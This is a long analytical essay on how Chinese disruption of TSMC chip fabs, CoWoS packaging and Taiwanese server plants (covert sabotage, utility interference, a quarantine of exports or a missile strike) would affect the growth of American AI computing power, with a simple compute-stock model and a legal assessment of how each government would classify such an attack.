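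TSMC is growing quickly in Taiwan too. It used to build five or six plants a year. In September it had 25 under construction worldwide, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times. They include an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan that should open in the first half of 2028. Arizona's output can therefore multiply without its share of the total rising much. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that American projects should raise the country's chipmaking capacity by about half by 2030, but that it would still have only about 10% of world output of chips of all kinds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wants to move about 40% of Taiwan's chipmaking to the United States.

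Texas has a smaller part in chipmaking so far. Samsung is building fabs in Taylor, with Tesla as its first major customer there. GlobalWafers has made blank wafers in Sherman since 2025. TSMC has sent a team to look at sites in the state. It is also discussing a role in Terafab, a fab Elon Musk's companies plan to build, but insists it would have to run any such plant itself.

### Packaging in Taiwan

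Processors made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, as the new GB300s did (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). All of TSMC's own packaging capacity is in Taiwan, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026), which relays unconfirmed reports from the Taiwanese press. Those reports put CoWoS packaging capacity at 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 two years later, with the expansion divided between Taiwan and Arizona.

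Packaging in the United States is still at least a year away. In June TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand advanced packaging in Arizona. Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, describes the agreement as a step towards a more complete chip supply chain in the United States. Amkor's plant should open in 2028 and TSMC's own in 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*.

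GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, will produce interposers for TSMC in New York State from the first half of 2028. An interposer is the layer of fine wiring under the processor and memory. The agreement does not cover the remaining steps, which are bonding the chips to the interposer, mounting the assembly on its base and testing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*.

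Intel's alternative to CoWoS joins the chips with small silicon bridges set into the base. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid expect Intel to have capacity equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, or 12% to 15% of what TSMC should have at the end of 2026. Nvidia would presumably have to redesign its existing processors for the different connections before Intel could package them. Until 2028, then, an attack on Taiwan's packaging lines would hold up most AI chips from Arizona as well as those from Taiwan.

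### Servers from Taiwanese companies and servers from Taiwan

Claims that Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's AI servers seem to count everything Taiwanese companies make, including at plants abroad. In *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kelly writes that Taiwan's contract manufacturers account for 80% to 90% of global server and notebook production and have factories in China, Mexico and the United States. Foxconn alone has about 40% of the AI server market, according to *Taiwan AI Servers* (Brown, 2026), but that share includes servers it assembles abroad.

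In the first half of 2026, Taiwan supplied 36% of American server imports and Mexico 34.5%. Mexico was ahead in the second quarter, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. These shares leave out servers assembled in American plants, so Taiwan's share of all the servers that American data centres install must be lower.

Some of the Mexican servers start in Taiwan, however. Mexico exported $82.9 billion of servers in those six months, nearly all of them to the United States, and imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026). If Mexican plants finished the imported servers and sent them on, about a third of the value of Mexico's server exports came from Taiwan. Adding that third to Taiwan's direct share suggests that nearly half of American server imports, by value, had passed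 through a plant on the island. The estimate is rough because some of the imports may have stayed in Mexico.

The industry numbers the stages of server assembly. Level 6 produces the tray that holds the processors, Level 10 a complete server, and Level 11 a finished rack. Edward Lin of the Market Intelligence and Consulting Institute in Taipei told the Taipei Times that Vietnamese plants mainly do Level 6, Mexican plants Level 10 and American plants Level 11, close to the cloud companies that buy the racks. Plants in Thailand and Malaysia assemble higher-end systems. Lin expects overseas production to grow but thinks Taiwan will remain the main base for AI servers. Taiwan should also keep the design and testing of new models for now, because so many chip and component suppliers are there.

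Texas matters more for servers than for chips. Foxconn, Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron all announced plans in 2025 to build AI servers there. These were the first American factories for all of them except Foxconn. All four also have large plants in northern Mexico that can supply the ones in Texas.

### How long replacement would take

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected 2026 spending to add almost no chips that year and only a few in 2027, according to Stratechery. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC later raised its 2026 budget for plant and equipment to $60–64 billion, but a larger budget does not shorten construction.

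After an attack, the work might take longer than Wei's estimate. Chipmakers would be trying to replace many fabs at once, with machines from the same few suppliers and engineers who might be unable to leave Taiwan. But TSMC could send machines meant for its new Taiwanese fabs to Arizona, where one building is finished and others are on the way.

Other chipmakers could not take over quickly. Getting a chip working on a new manufacturing process takes years, according to Stratechery, so a company that designed a processor for TSMC cannot just order the same one from Samsung or Intel. RAND researchers ran an exercise in which American officials and representatives of chip-dependent industries responded to a loss of Taiwanese supply. The participants generally found no good short-term options, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*.

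Server plants are easier to replace than chip fabs. Foxconn announced in October 2024 that it would build the world's largest assembly site for Nvidia's GB200, the GB300's predecessor, in Guadalajara, and it expected to open the site in early 2026, well under two years later. Existing plants could add shifts or assembly lines sooner. Sabotage would probably disrupt new server models more than current ones, because engineers in Taiwan develop and test them first.

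An attack on the server plants alone would leave the chip supply intact. Chip owners could store any chips that the remaining plants couldn't yet build into servers, and install them later. American data centres would fall behind for some months and then catch up. Destroying a fab, by contrast, would eliminate every chip it would have made before its replacement opened.

The loss of packaging lines would fall somewhere between the loss of fabs and the loss of server plants. Dies can be stored until packaging resumes, but new lines take about as long to build as a fab. A government that wanted to slow American AI for more than a few months would therefore target the fabs or the CoWoS packaging lines. Foxconn's Mexican plants would then be undamaged but would soon have few AI chips to assemble into servers.

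### The stock of computing power

A short calculation gives an idea of the damage. Let the total computing power of all installed AI chips be 1 on the day of the attack, and suppose it would have doubled every D months. After t months without an attack, it would have reached 2^(t/D), of which 2^(t/D) − 1 would be new. If only a share r of the new supply survives, the stock after t months, as a fraction of what it would have been, is:

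[1 + r(2^(t/D) − 1)] / 2^(t/D)

The best current value for D is about nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. This figure is for new supply, but when supply grows at a steady rate, the total stock soon grows at the same rate. The same page separately estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives almost the same doubling time. An earlier estimate, summarised in *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), was six to eight months.

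r is harder to estimate. For an attack in 2027, it would be close to 0 at first because no packaging lines would be available for Arizona's processors. Intel's capacity might raise it to about 0.1 if companies could redesign their chips in time. For an attack in about 2029, with the Arizona packaging plants working, 0.3 seems possible but optimistic. The table uses a D of nine months.

| Share of new supply that survives | Stock after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
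|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| r = 0.1 | 67% | 46% | 24% |
| r = 0.3 | 74% | 58% | 41% |

If a tenth of supply survived, American AI developers would have less than half the computing power they would otherwise have had after one year, and about a quarter after two. Those shares would be 37% and 18% if the stock would otherwise have doubled every seven months, or 55% and about 33% if growth slowed to one doubling a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the data.

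The loss is large only compared with the growth that developers would otherwise have had. With r at 0.1, their computing power would still grow by 15% in the first year after the attack and by 53% over two years. Without the attack, they would have reached that two-year level in less than six months.

The formula leaves out chips that have already left Taiwan. Some would be in warehouses, server plants or racks waiting for electricity. If these chips covered three months of normal supply, the stock after a year would be 55%, rather than 46%, of what it would have been without the sabotage.

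The estimate also ignores chip retirements, which would shrink the stock but have little effect at first because most of the chips are new. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the total. At a nine-month doubling time, their share is about 84%. Owners would also keep old chips running longer if they couldn't buy new ones.

The Phoenix fabs make chips for Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia. Washington could reduce the loss by ordering the fabs to make AI processors first, which would raise r once there were packaging lines to finish the chips.

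Companies that run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, may lose more than measures of raw computing power suggest. Agents rely heavily on memory and on the links between chips, both of which have improved quickly. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI. If it would otherwise have kept growing at that rate, and only a tenth of the new supply survived, developers would have about 30% of the capacity they expected after a year.

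### A project that already has its hardware

By early 2026, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia processors that analysts use as a unit, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The chips they already have would keep working if TSMC stopped production.

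A strike on the fabs is therefore a poor way to stop a project that is close to success. A laboratory that uses a fifth of America's AI chips and needs twice as many could rent or borrow another fifth from companies that use them to answer customers' questions. The government might arrange this if it thought the project would decide the contest with China, and an attack on Taiwan would be a strong reason to think so. The laboratory might then get its chips sooner than it would have without the attack.

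The strike would do much more harm to a project that needed ten times the entire current stock. Without an attack, the stock would reach that level in about 30 months. If only a tenth of the new supply survived and nobody rebuilt the fabs, it would take nearly five years. Rebuilding would shorten the wait, but the delay could still be long enough to matter to Beijing. Whether the fabs are a worthwhile target therefore depends on how much more hardware superintelligence needs, which nobody knows.

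### What China's own AI would lose

Beijing would care about its position relative to the United States, so it would have to subtract its own losses from America's. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is a ratio of about seven to one.

Much of China's computing power comes from chips made in Taiwan. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in chips equal to 660,000 H100s through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Those chips, and the Nvidia chips China has bought legally, depend on TSMC. Epoch AI notes that its estimate leaves out the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, which would also stop growing without TSMC.

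Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the world's total, so Huawei supplies at most about 2.5%, or a quarter of China's share. That share has averaged a tenth of the world's total since 2022, though it may be different now. Other Chinese chipmakers add to Huawei's output, so a reasonable guess is that between a quarter and a half of China's new supply would survive an attack on Taiwan.

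Suppose that American and Chinese stocks of AI computing power would otherwise have doubled every nine months, and that America kept only a tenth of its new supply. If China kept a quarter of its new supply, America's lead would fall from about 7:1 to 6:1 after a year and just under 5:1 after two. If China kept half, the lead would be just under 5:1 after a year and 3:1 after two. China would gain ground, but after a year its AI developers would have only 55% to 70% of the computing power they would otherwise have had.

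China would gain on the United States faster in new chip production than in total computing power. If Nvidia kept only a tenth of its output, Huawei could go from making less than 4% as much as Nvidia to making nearly 40% as much. But China has so much less computing power now that overtaking the United States would take years. If the world's present stock is 100 units, the United States has 72 and China has 10. With the stock doubling every nine months, about 60 of the 100 units are less than a year old, and Huawei made about 1.5 of those. If Huawei doubled its production every year and the United States received no new chips, China would catch up in four to five years. If total Chinese production were twice Huawei's, it would take three to four years. Both are longer than the two to three years Wei estimates for building a new fab.

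Huawei might struggle to keep doubling its output. Epoch AI expects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. An attack on Taiwan could well lead South Korea to stop selling memory to China. Chinese data centres are also starting from a low base. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

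### What the rest of the economy would lose

The damage would spread far beyond AI. A 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast an 11% fall in American output if the supply of chips from Taiwan stopped, according to Jacobs. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce world output by about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6%, in its first year (Insurance Journal, 2026). A limited strike should do less damage unless it led to a full war. China's economy would suffer too, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the American economy.

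### Whether the window is closing

The relocation schedule partly supports the warning that Beijing's opportunity to cut off American AI is shrinking. It has already shrunk considerably for servers, because Mexico now supplies almost as many as Taiwan. Arizona will produce more wafers when its second fab opens in 2027, but packaging will still limit supply, so an attack in late 2027 would do nearly as much harm as one today. The potential harm should fall more in 2028 and 2029, if Amkor and TSMC open their Arizona packaging plants on time.

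Even then, Beijing's opportunity would shrink gradually. If r rose from 0.1 to 0.3, a strike would leave American developers with 58% of their expected computing power after a year instead of 46%. That difference gives Beijing little reason to go to war in 2027 rather than wait until 2030. It is also uncertain whether r will reach 0.3 by 2030, because Arizona's capacity would have to grow much faster than Taiwan's, and TSMC is building more fabs and packaging lines in Taiwan too.

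The growth of the installed stock of chips is a stronger reason for an attacker to act soon. If an American project needed four times the computing power the country has now, that much could be available in 18 months, in mid-2028. An attack after that would be too late to deny the project its chips, even if every new chip still came from Taiwan. If the project needed a hundred times as much, the new plants in Arizona would matter more, because it would still need chips after they opened.

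## Which disruptions could stay below open war

If America's stock of AI chips would otherwise double every nine months, new supply would have to stop completely for nine months before American developers had half the computing power they expected. Beijing would presumably rather achieve this without a war. It might hide its role in the disruption, or act openly but hurt nobody and offer to stop in return for concessions.

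The table compares four kinds of disruption. Its first row draws on accidents at TSMC, and the other rows are rougher judgements.

| Disruption | How long output would stop | How surely the author would be known | How many people would be hurt | Could it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert intrusion or insider act | Days to a few weeks | Suspicion likely, public proof difficult | Probably nobody | Yes, TSMC could make up much of the lost output |
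| Interference with shared utilities | Hours to weeks | Suspicion likely, and stronger the longer it lasted | Possibly many, mostly outside the fabs | Mostly, once service returned |
| Quarantine that stops exports | Production continues, but deliveries stop for as long as Beijing chooses | Certain, since Beijing would announce it | Few at first, more if food and fuel ran short | Yes, within weeks |
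| Missile strike | Years | Certain | Anything from a few to thousands | No |

### What accidents have cost TSMC

On 3 August 2018, a computer virus spread through TSMC's plants in Taiwan after staff made a mistake while installing software for a new tool. Two days later, TSMC (2018) reported that about 80% of the affected tools were working again and that it expected the rest back the next day. It estimated the loss at about 3% of that quarter's revenue. In October, TSMC (2018) lowered the estimate to about 2% and said it had made up about three-quarters of the affected shipments.

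Early in 2019, TSMC had to scrap many wafers because a supplier had delivered a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive film on each wafer. TSMC (2019) expected to lose about $550 million of revenue in the first quarter, roughly a week's worth, and to make up the wafers in the second. It also brought forward some other work, and TSMC (2019) later put the net effect at about 3.5% of first-quarter revenue.

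The earthquake of 3 April 2024 was Taiwan's largest in 25 years. More than 70% of the tools in TSMC's fabs were working again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day, according to the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). The company scrapped some unfinished wafers, but its buildings and EUV machines were undamaged. In its annual report, TSMC put the loss at about NT$3 billion after insurance, or roughly $93 million. Revenue for the quarter still rose 10.3% to $20.82 billion, as TSMC (2024) announced that July.

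A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost more because it hit the fabs in southern Taiwan that make 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips, according to the Taipei Times. TSMC (2025) estimated the loss at NT$5.3 billion, about $161 million, and expected first-quarter revenue near the bottom of its forecast range of $25 billion to $25.8 billion. The bottom of that range is below the middle by about a day and a half's revenue. TSMC did not give a recovery time, but TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reports that normal production resumed within a few days. TSMC left its full-year outlook unchanged.

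Disruptions of this size would make little difference to an AI race. After a week without any new supply, American developers would be less than 2% short of the computing power they expected. The shortfall would be about 7% after a month and 21% after three. TSMC is now short of capacity, so it might find lost production harder to make up than in 2019, when demand was weak. Even if it never made up a lost week, developers would miss only that week's supply.

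### Covert intrusions and insiders

TSMC's past accidents suggest how much damage a covert act might do, but a saboteur could do more because he would intend harm. TSMC, its customers and its investors would notice a serious stoppage at once. The company publicly described the 2018 virus within two days. But investigators might take much longer to find out who was responsible, and a government that knew might not want to reveal how it found out.

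Secrecy would also limit what Beijing could achieve. If it wanted to warn Washington to stop a particular AI project, American officials would have to know who had caused the damage and why, and Beijing couldn't tell them that while denying responsibility.

Two cases from 2026 show that people want TSMC's secrets and that data about its staff can leak, but neither shows preparation for sabotage. On 20 July, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager, surnamed Chen, for allegedly copying 21 documents to use in China, and they are seeking a seven-year prison sentence. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets*, TSMC itself detected the copying and recovered all the documents. Prosecutors described it as Taiwan's first case of alleged theft of "national core technologies" for use in China.

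Prosecutors say that between May 2023 and February 2024 Chen worked with Ding Xiaohu, who was born in Hong Kong, to set up a company in China that would analyse chip materials. The pair allegedly planned to recruit large numbers of Taiwanese engineers, and Chen took the documents to prove his expertise to Chinese investors. Herald Business' *Taiwan prosecutors seek 7-year prison term for ex-TSMC employee* adds that Ding was already facing espionage charges for allegedly recruiting Taiwanese military personnel on instructions from an office of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He died in detention in February.

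The alleged link to the Chinese military makes this more than ordinary employee theft. A network that recruits insiders to copy documents could later ask them for other things, such as sabotage. But the charges concern theft, and the alleged plan was to use Taiwanese knowledge to build a Chinese competitor. In April, a Taiwanese court had already imposed sentences of up to ten years for stealing and leaking TSMC's secrets. It also fined the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines, according to ABC Color's *La Fiscalía taiwanesa acusa a un exdirectivo de TSMC* (2026). These secrets could evidently find buyers outside China too.

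In November, someone offered personal data on TSMC employees for sale online. The seller claimed about 46,000 records, including addresses and bank details, and wanted three bitcoin, just under $200,000. TechRadar's *TSMC confirms cyberattack and data breach* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the data matched records held by a cloud provider and had nothing to do with its operations or customers. TSMC had found no evidence of a break-in to its own systems. The Tribune's *TSMC confirms employee data leak, hackers claim access to 46,000 records* notes that the company has not confirmed the number of records. A foreign intelligence service might find such data useful, but a public sale at that price looks like ordinary crime.

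### Shared utilities

Fabs need steady electricity and water, which they draw from supplies shared with the rest of Taiwan. TSMC tells investors that trouble at its electricity supplier or at other users of the same grid has occasionally caused outages, dips and surges, some of which interrupted its operations. It also warns that drought and water rationing could interrupt them. Since utilities sometimes fail without sabotage, Beijing might hope that a short interruption it caused would be mistaken for an accident.

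This disguise would work only for a short interruption. Engineers would look for the cause of a longer one, and Taiwan's government would suspect China whether or not they found it. Suspicion already falls on China quickly. Sen's *TSMC Confirms Employee Data Leak Through Cloud Provider* relays a claim by Dream, an Israeli AI company, that suspected China-linked hackers attacked Taiwanese government systems in the summer of 2026, then reportedly moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. This evidence is thin and second-hand, and Sen mentions no loss of power, but the reported attacks are more relevant to sabotage than document theft is.

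Interference with utilities is also the hardest of the four disruptions to present as a move against American AI. A power cut long enough to matter to Nvidia would also affect homes, hospitals and water pumps, and some people might die. TSMC could probably restart its fabs within days of power returning, as it did after the earthquakes, so Beijing would have to keep much of the island short of power for months to have a large effect on AI.

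### A missile strike

A missile strike could stop production long enough to matter, since a new fab takes two to three years to build, but nobody would doubt who had fired the missiles. It would also probably kill workers at any hour, because TSMC's fabs run day and night. The company reportedly employed more than 90,000 people at the end of 2025. Beijing could save lives by warning the staff to leave, but it would then be announcing an attack on Taiwan in advance.

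Beijing also couldn't undo the strike if Washington agreed a week later to limit its AI projects. The threat of a strike might be useful in negotiations, but Beijing could no longer use that threat after carrying it out.

### The trade-off between effect and deniability

Any disruption that Beijing could plausibly deny would therefore probably be too small to slow American AI by much.

An attacker could try to get round this by doing a little damage repeatedly. A hidden fault might go unnoticed for longer than a sudden stoppage, but it would have to be small. If it reduced the supply of new AI chips by 5% for a year, American developers would end the year with only about 3% less computing power than they expected. A series of larger incidents would do more damage in total, but each one would make bad luck a less plausible explanation and, as Barnett and Scher point out, the defender learns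 from each attack.

Stuxnet is a partial counterexample, because it damaged Iran's centrifuges for some time before outsiders identified it. But Iran's programme was secretive and had no customers waiting for deliveries. TSMC makes chips for some of the world's largest companies, reports its revenue every month and has to explain any large shortfall to its shareholders.

A small disruption would also be least useful when a laboratory is close to success, which is when Beijing would be most desperate. The laboratory would already have most of its chips by then, so a short delay would do little.

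Beijing can also act openly and still try to avoid war. In a quarantine, it would control the ships and aircraft entering or leaving Taiwan, call this law enforcement, and deny that it was an act of war.

### How a quarantine of chip exports would work

*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), an essay for Rice University's Baker Institute, describes a hypothetical quarantine of Taiwan in the summer of 2027. China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May. It then demands that aircraft bound for Taiwan first land at Xiamen or Quanzhou, in China, and that ships call at a Chinese port or stop in an inspection zone off Fujian province. Chinese vessels and aircraft turn back those that don't comply. London insurers issue warnings, many shipping companies stay away, and most air cargo services stop flying. Food and fuel run low in Taiwan, and more people there call for an accommodation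 with Beijing.

In this scenario, China is trying to capture the chip industry. Xi personally assures the suppliers and customers of TSMC and two other Taiwanese chipmakers that their shipments are safe, and that coal and gas shipments for the power plants that serve the fabs are safe too. Chinese investors then offer to buy 51% of TSMC, whose market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. If TSMC and the Taiwanese government accept, China will protect all traffic to and from the island. Otherwise, the exercises may continue for weeks or months.

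A government that wanted to slow American AI would let food, fuel and chipmaking materials into Taiwan but stop AI chips and servers from leaving. TSMC would keep making chips, and the finished ones would pile up in warehouses. The government would not have to damage a fab, and no one would have to fire a shot if everyone obeyed the inspectors enforcing this.

After six months without new chips, American developers would be more than a third short of the computing power they expected. But by then Taiwan would have six months' worth of chips in storage. If Beijing lifted the quarantine, those chips could be in data centres within weeks or months, and most of the shortfall would disappear. A quarantine would delay American AI without doing the lasting damage of a missile strike.

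This is an advantage in bargaining, because Beijing could release some of the chips in return for a pause in a particular American project, and stop them again if Washington broke its word. Collins and Erickson point out that China could also vary the pressure by using anything from maritime militia boats to warships. This flexibility would make it harder for American officials to decide when a nuisance had become something worth fighting over.

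China might also lose less by blocking chip shipments than by destroying a fab, because it could let through chips bound for Chinese factories. But Taiwan would have to agree to sell them. Taiwan would lose a great deal by refusing, because mainland China and Hong Kong buy a large share of its exports, but it could threaten to withhold those chips until Beijing let the other shipments through.

### What China has rehearsed

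In June 2026 China's coast guard began regular patrols, which it calls "law enforcement", off Taiwan's east coast. Two ships joined the 31 October patrol, and state media showed one announcing its purpose by radio. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says China harassing shipping with east coast patrol* (2026) reports that Taiwanese officials believe China is practising for a blockade with a mix of military, paramilitary and civilian vessels. Taipei regards the waters off the east coast as a vital supply route in a war.

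In early November, China held a much larger, unannounced exercise. A Taiwanese security official said that more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels had gathered in the region at one point. That was more than in "Justice Mission 2025", China's last named exercise around Taiwan. In The Straits Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, the official compares China to a robber who keeps his gun in his coat pocket, so the bank teller is frightened but nobody sets off the alarm. Beijing has described its aircraft carrier's part in the activity as routine.

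Taiwan's defence ministry says in its 2026 report on China's military that Chinese exercises increasingly focus on blockades or quarantines by sea and air, and that some have combined military and law-enforcement units. The ministry still considers China's ability to land a large force on the island "insufficient", according to RTP's *Taiwan diz que China está a intensificar preparativos para eventual bloqueio* (2026). If that is right, a quarantine is currently a more realistic option for Beijing than an invasion.

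Taiwan's annual Han Kuang exercise in August gave quarantine and blockade a central place for the first time. In one scenario, the west coast ports were closed and supplies had to come in from the east. The navy and coast guard held their first joint anti-blockade drill, escorting a mock merchant ship to eastern ports and then protecting its cargo on the way inland (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan Navy, Coast Guard hold first joint anti-blockade drill*, 2026).

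Most of this evidence comes from Taiwanese officials, who have reason to draw attention to the threat. It concerns pressure on Taiwan in general, mainly on the imports it needs. None of these accounts describes an exercise in blocking chip exports.

### Whether a quarantine is an exception

A quarantine is the best candidate for an effective disruption short of war because it might last long enough to matter while hurting few people. Collins and Erickson give a good reason why Washington might tolerate one, at least for a while. They write that to "throw the first kinetic punch" against a quarantine would be very different from fighting off an invasion. They recall that the United States led a coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but doubt that many countries would join a similar campaign against a nuclear-armed China on which their supply chains depend. They still call their scenario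 a "low-probability, high-impact contingency".

However, aiming it at AI would be difficult. Chips are small and valuable and usually travel by air, so patrols at sea would barely affect them. China would have to control cargo flights, which is more dangerous than stopping a ship, because a plane that ignores an order can't be boarded. Inspectors would also have to separate AI chips from all the others.

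Even if China exempted everything else, airlines and shipping companies might not take the risk. Commercial traffic avoided the area when China held exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei. If insurers were similarly cautious about a selective quarantine, Taiwan might run short of fuel and its fabs might run short of materials. The quarantine would then harm the whole population and might stop chip production as well as exports.

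American countermeasures could also stop production. Collins and Erickson suggest that Washington might answer Chinese coercion with sanctions, including an embargo on the software and materials that TSMC needs. An embargo makes sense if China is trying to gain control of the company. If China's aim were to keep chips from American developers, the embargo would help cut off that supply.

The quarantine also depends on others cooperating. In the Baker Institute scenario, the White House has so far refused to send US forces through the exercise zones, and Beijing can keep up the pressure without attacking anyone. But Washington would have a more direct interest in breaking a quarantine aimed at American AI. It could send military aircraft to collect the chips, and a modest number of flights could probably carry a large part of the output. Beijing would then be the side that had to choose between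 firing first and letting the planes leave.

Washington might hesitate for weeks before trying an airlift, which would gain Beijing some delay. But Beijing could not count on the months it would need to change the course of the AI race, because the case for an airlift would grow stronger as the quarantine did more harm to American developers.

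## Sabotage of American AI or an attack on Taiwan: how each government would class it

China could hardly hide a disruption that lasted long enough to slow American AI, so it would have to justify it. Within days, Taipei would be deciding whether to shoot back, Washington whether to fight, and other governments whether to impose sanctions.

### The claim Beijing could make

Beijing's best argument for a strike on the fabs would start from sovereignty. Beijing holds that Taiwan is a Chinese province, and any government may decide what the factories on its territory export. It could order TSMC to stop making AI chips for American developers, expecting the company to ignore the order. It could then class a strike on the fabs as enforcing an export ban against a Chinese company.

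A spokesman would then explain why these chips were treated this way. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022 for national security reasons, so he could say that his government was only accepting the American view that the chips matter to national security. He could also cite Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of MAIM, which argues that a bid for AI dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence.

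Finally, he would say that China had landed no troops, closed no ports and made no demand about the island's future, and that it had spared the older fabs that make chips for cars and refrigerators. He would add that China would compensate the workers and their families and regarded the matter as closed.

No Chinese official or scholar is known to have made this claim. That is weak evidence about Beijing's thinking, because a government planning such a strike would not publish its excuse beforehand, and much Chinese strategic writing never reaches foreign readers. The claim is reconstructed from American theory and China's long-standing position on Taiwan.

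### Where the claim breaks down

If Taiwan is part of China, as Beijing claims, a Chinese missile strike on a factory there would destroy the property of Beijing's own people and probably kill some of them. A government that controls a province uses inspectors and court orders against a factory that breaks the law, so using missiles would show that Beijing does not govern Taiwan.

If the target is American, Beijing has used force against US interests and said publicly that it intended to. Its spokesman could not then easily fall back on the sovereignty argument, which depends on the action being domestic law enforcement, because self-defence requires a foreign enemy.

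China's own laws also give little support to a claim that a strike on Taiwan's fabs was sabotage of American AI and not an attack on Taiwan. The 2005 law on "non-peaceful means" allows them in three circumstances: Taiwan has seceded, a major event would lead to its secession, or the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. None of these concerns AI. The same law commits the state to do its utmost to protect the lives and property of civilians and foreigners in Taiwan if it uses force. Beijing might instead cite its national defence law, which since a 2020 revision has listed threats to the country's "development interests" among the grounds for mobilisation. That phrase could cover an American lead in AI, but it could also cover nearly anything else, so citing it would not reassure anyone that the strike was a special case.

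The promise to leave the island's status alone would be hard to believe because an invasion would probably also open with missiles. Taiwanese commanders watching the first salvo could not know whether a second would follow. Even if none did, Taiwan would be poorer and more frightened, which would help Beijing in any later negotiation about unification.

### What Taipei would count as a first strike

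Taiwan's armed forces have long said that they will not fire the first shot. This used to mean waiting for China to fire shells or missiles. In October 2022, after Chinese drones had flown over outlying islands, the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators that Taiwan would now treat any Chinese aircraft, including a drone, entering its territorial airspace as a first strike.

A missile fired at a fab meets both the old definition and the new one, regardless of what the fab makes or who buys its chips. Sabotage by a hacker or a bribed engineer that stopped the same fab would meet neither, so Taipei would have to decide at the time whether to treat it as an attack or a crime. If Taiwan ever accepted Beijing's label, it would probably be in a case like this, and only because the government might prefer not to escalate.

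Taiwanese politicians would have to treat an attack on TSMC as an attack on Taiwan. The company accounts for more than a third of the value of the island's stock market, and people call it the "sacred mountain" that protects the nation. Taiwan's government is its largest single shareholder, with about 6%, and most of the engineers and technicians inside the fabs are Taiwanese citizens. A president who told their families that the missiles were meant to harm an AI laboratory in California would soon lose office.

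Foreigners, however, hold more than 70% of TSMC's shares, and about a fifth of all its shares trade in New York as American depositary receipts. Beijing might cite this to argue that it had hit foreign investors, many of them American. The International Court of Justice rejected similar reasoning in the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, in which Belgium sought compensation from Spain for Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. The court held that the claim belonged in principle to the country of incorporation. Under that rule, TSMC is Taiwanese regardless of who holds its shares.

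### What the Taiwan Relations Act requires

American policy rests on the *Taiwan Relations Act*, which Congress passed in 1979 after Washington moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing. The act treats any effort "to determine the future of Taiwan by other than peaceful means", including boycotts and embargoes, as a threat to peace. China could argue that this clause doesn't cover sabotage aimed at American AI, because such sabotage isn't an attempt to determine Taiwan's future.

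Another clause in the same list does not have this gap, because it applies whatever the attacker's motive. It commits the United States to keeping the capacity to resist force "or other forms of coercion" that would endanger "the security, or the social or economic system, of the people on Taiwan". Wrecking the island's largest company would jeopardise Taiwan's economic system whether China wanted to take the territory, obtain the chips or slow OpenAI. Congress also defined "Taiwan", where the context requires, to include companies created under the island's laws, so it plainly had more in mind than the government and army.

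But the Act does not oblige the United States to fight, even though it requires the country to keep the capacity to resist. If a threat arises, the president must promptly inform Congress, and the two then decide on "appropriate action" under the Constitution. War, sanctions, more arms for Taiwan or a stern statement would each comply with the Act.

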